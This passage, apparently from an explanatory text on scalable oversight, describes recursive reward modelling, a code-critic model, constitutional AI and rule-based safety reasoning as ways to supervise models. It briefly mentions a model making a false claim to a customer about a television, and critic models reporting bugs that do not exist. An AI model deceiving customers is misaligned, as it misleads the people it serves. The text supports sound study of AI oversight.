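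Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018. People train assistants on tasks they can judge, then use those assistants to judge harder tasks, and repeat the process. OpenAI tested one round of this kind of help in 2024 with a model that criticises code. Reviewers who used the model did better than unaided reviewers about 60% of the time, although the model sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Over many rounds, an early assistant's mistakes could affect every later assistant. Researchers could measure the benefit because they already knew the right answers, but an overseer of a more capable system may not know them.

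Developers can also replace many individual judgements with written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. A model then chooses which of two answers follows the principles better, and these choices train a reward model. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that similar AI feedback works about as well as human feedback. Major developers now use written principles in training. In 2024 OpenAI described a method that teaches models to reason about written safety rules before they answer, and in January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution that explains the reasons for its principles. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a model applying such principles could supply the approval in MONA. A rule against deceiving customers excludes the false claim about the television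 without requiring the model to predict what the customer will do. But if the principle is to serve her long-term interests, the model still has to predict consequences.
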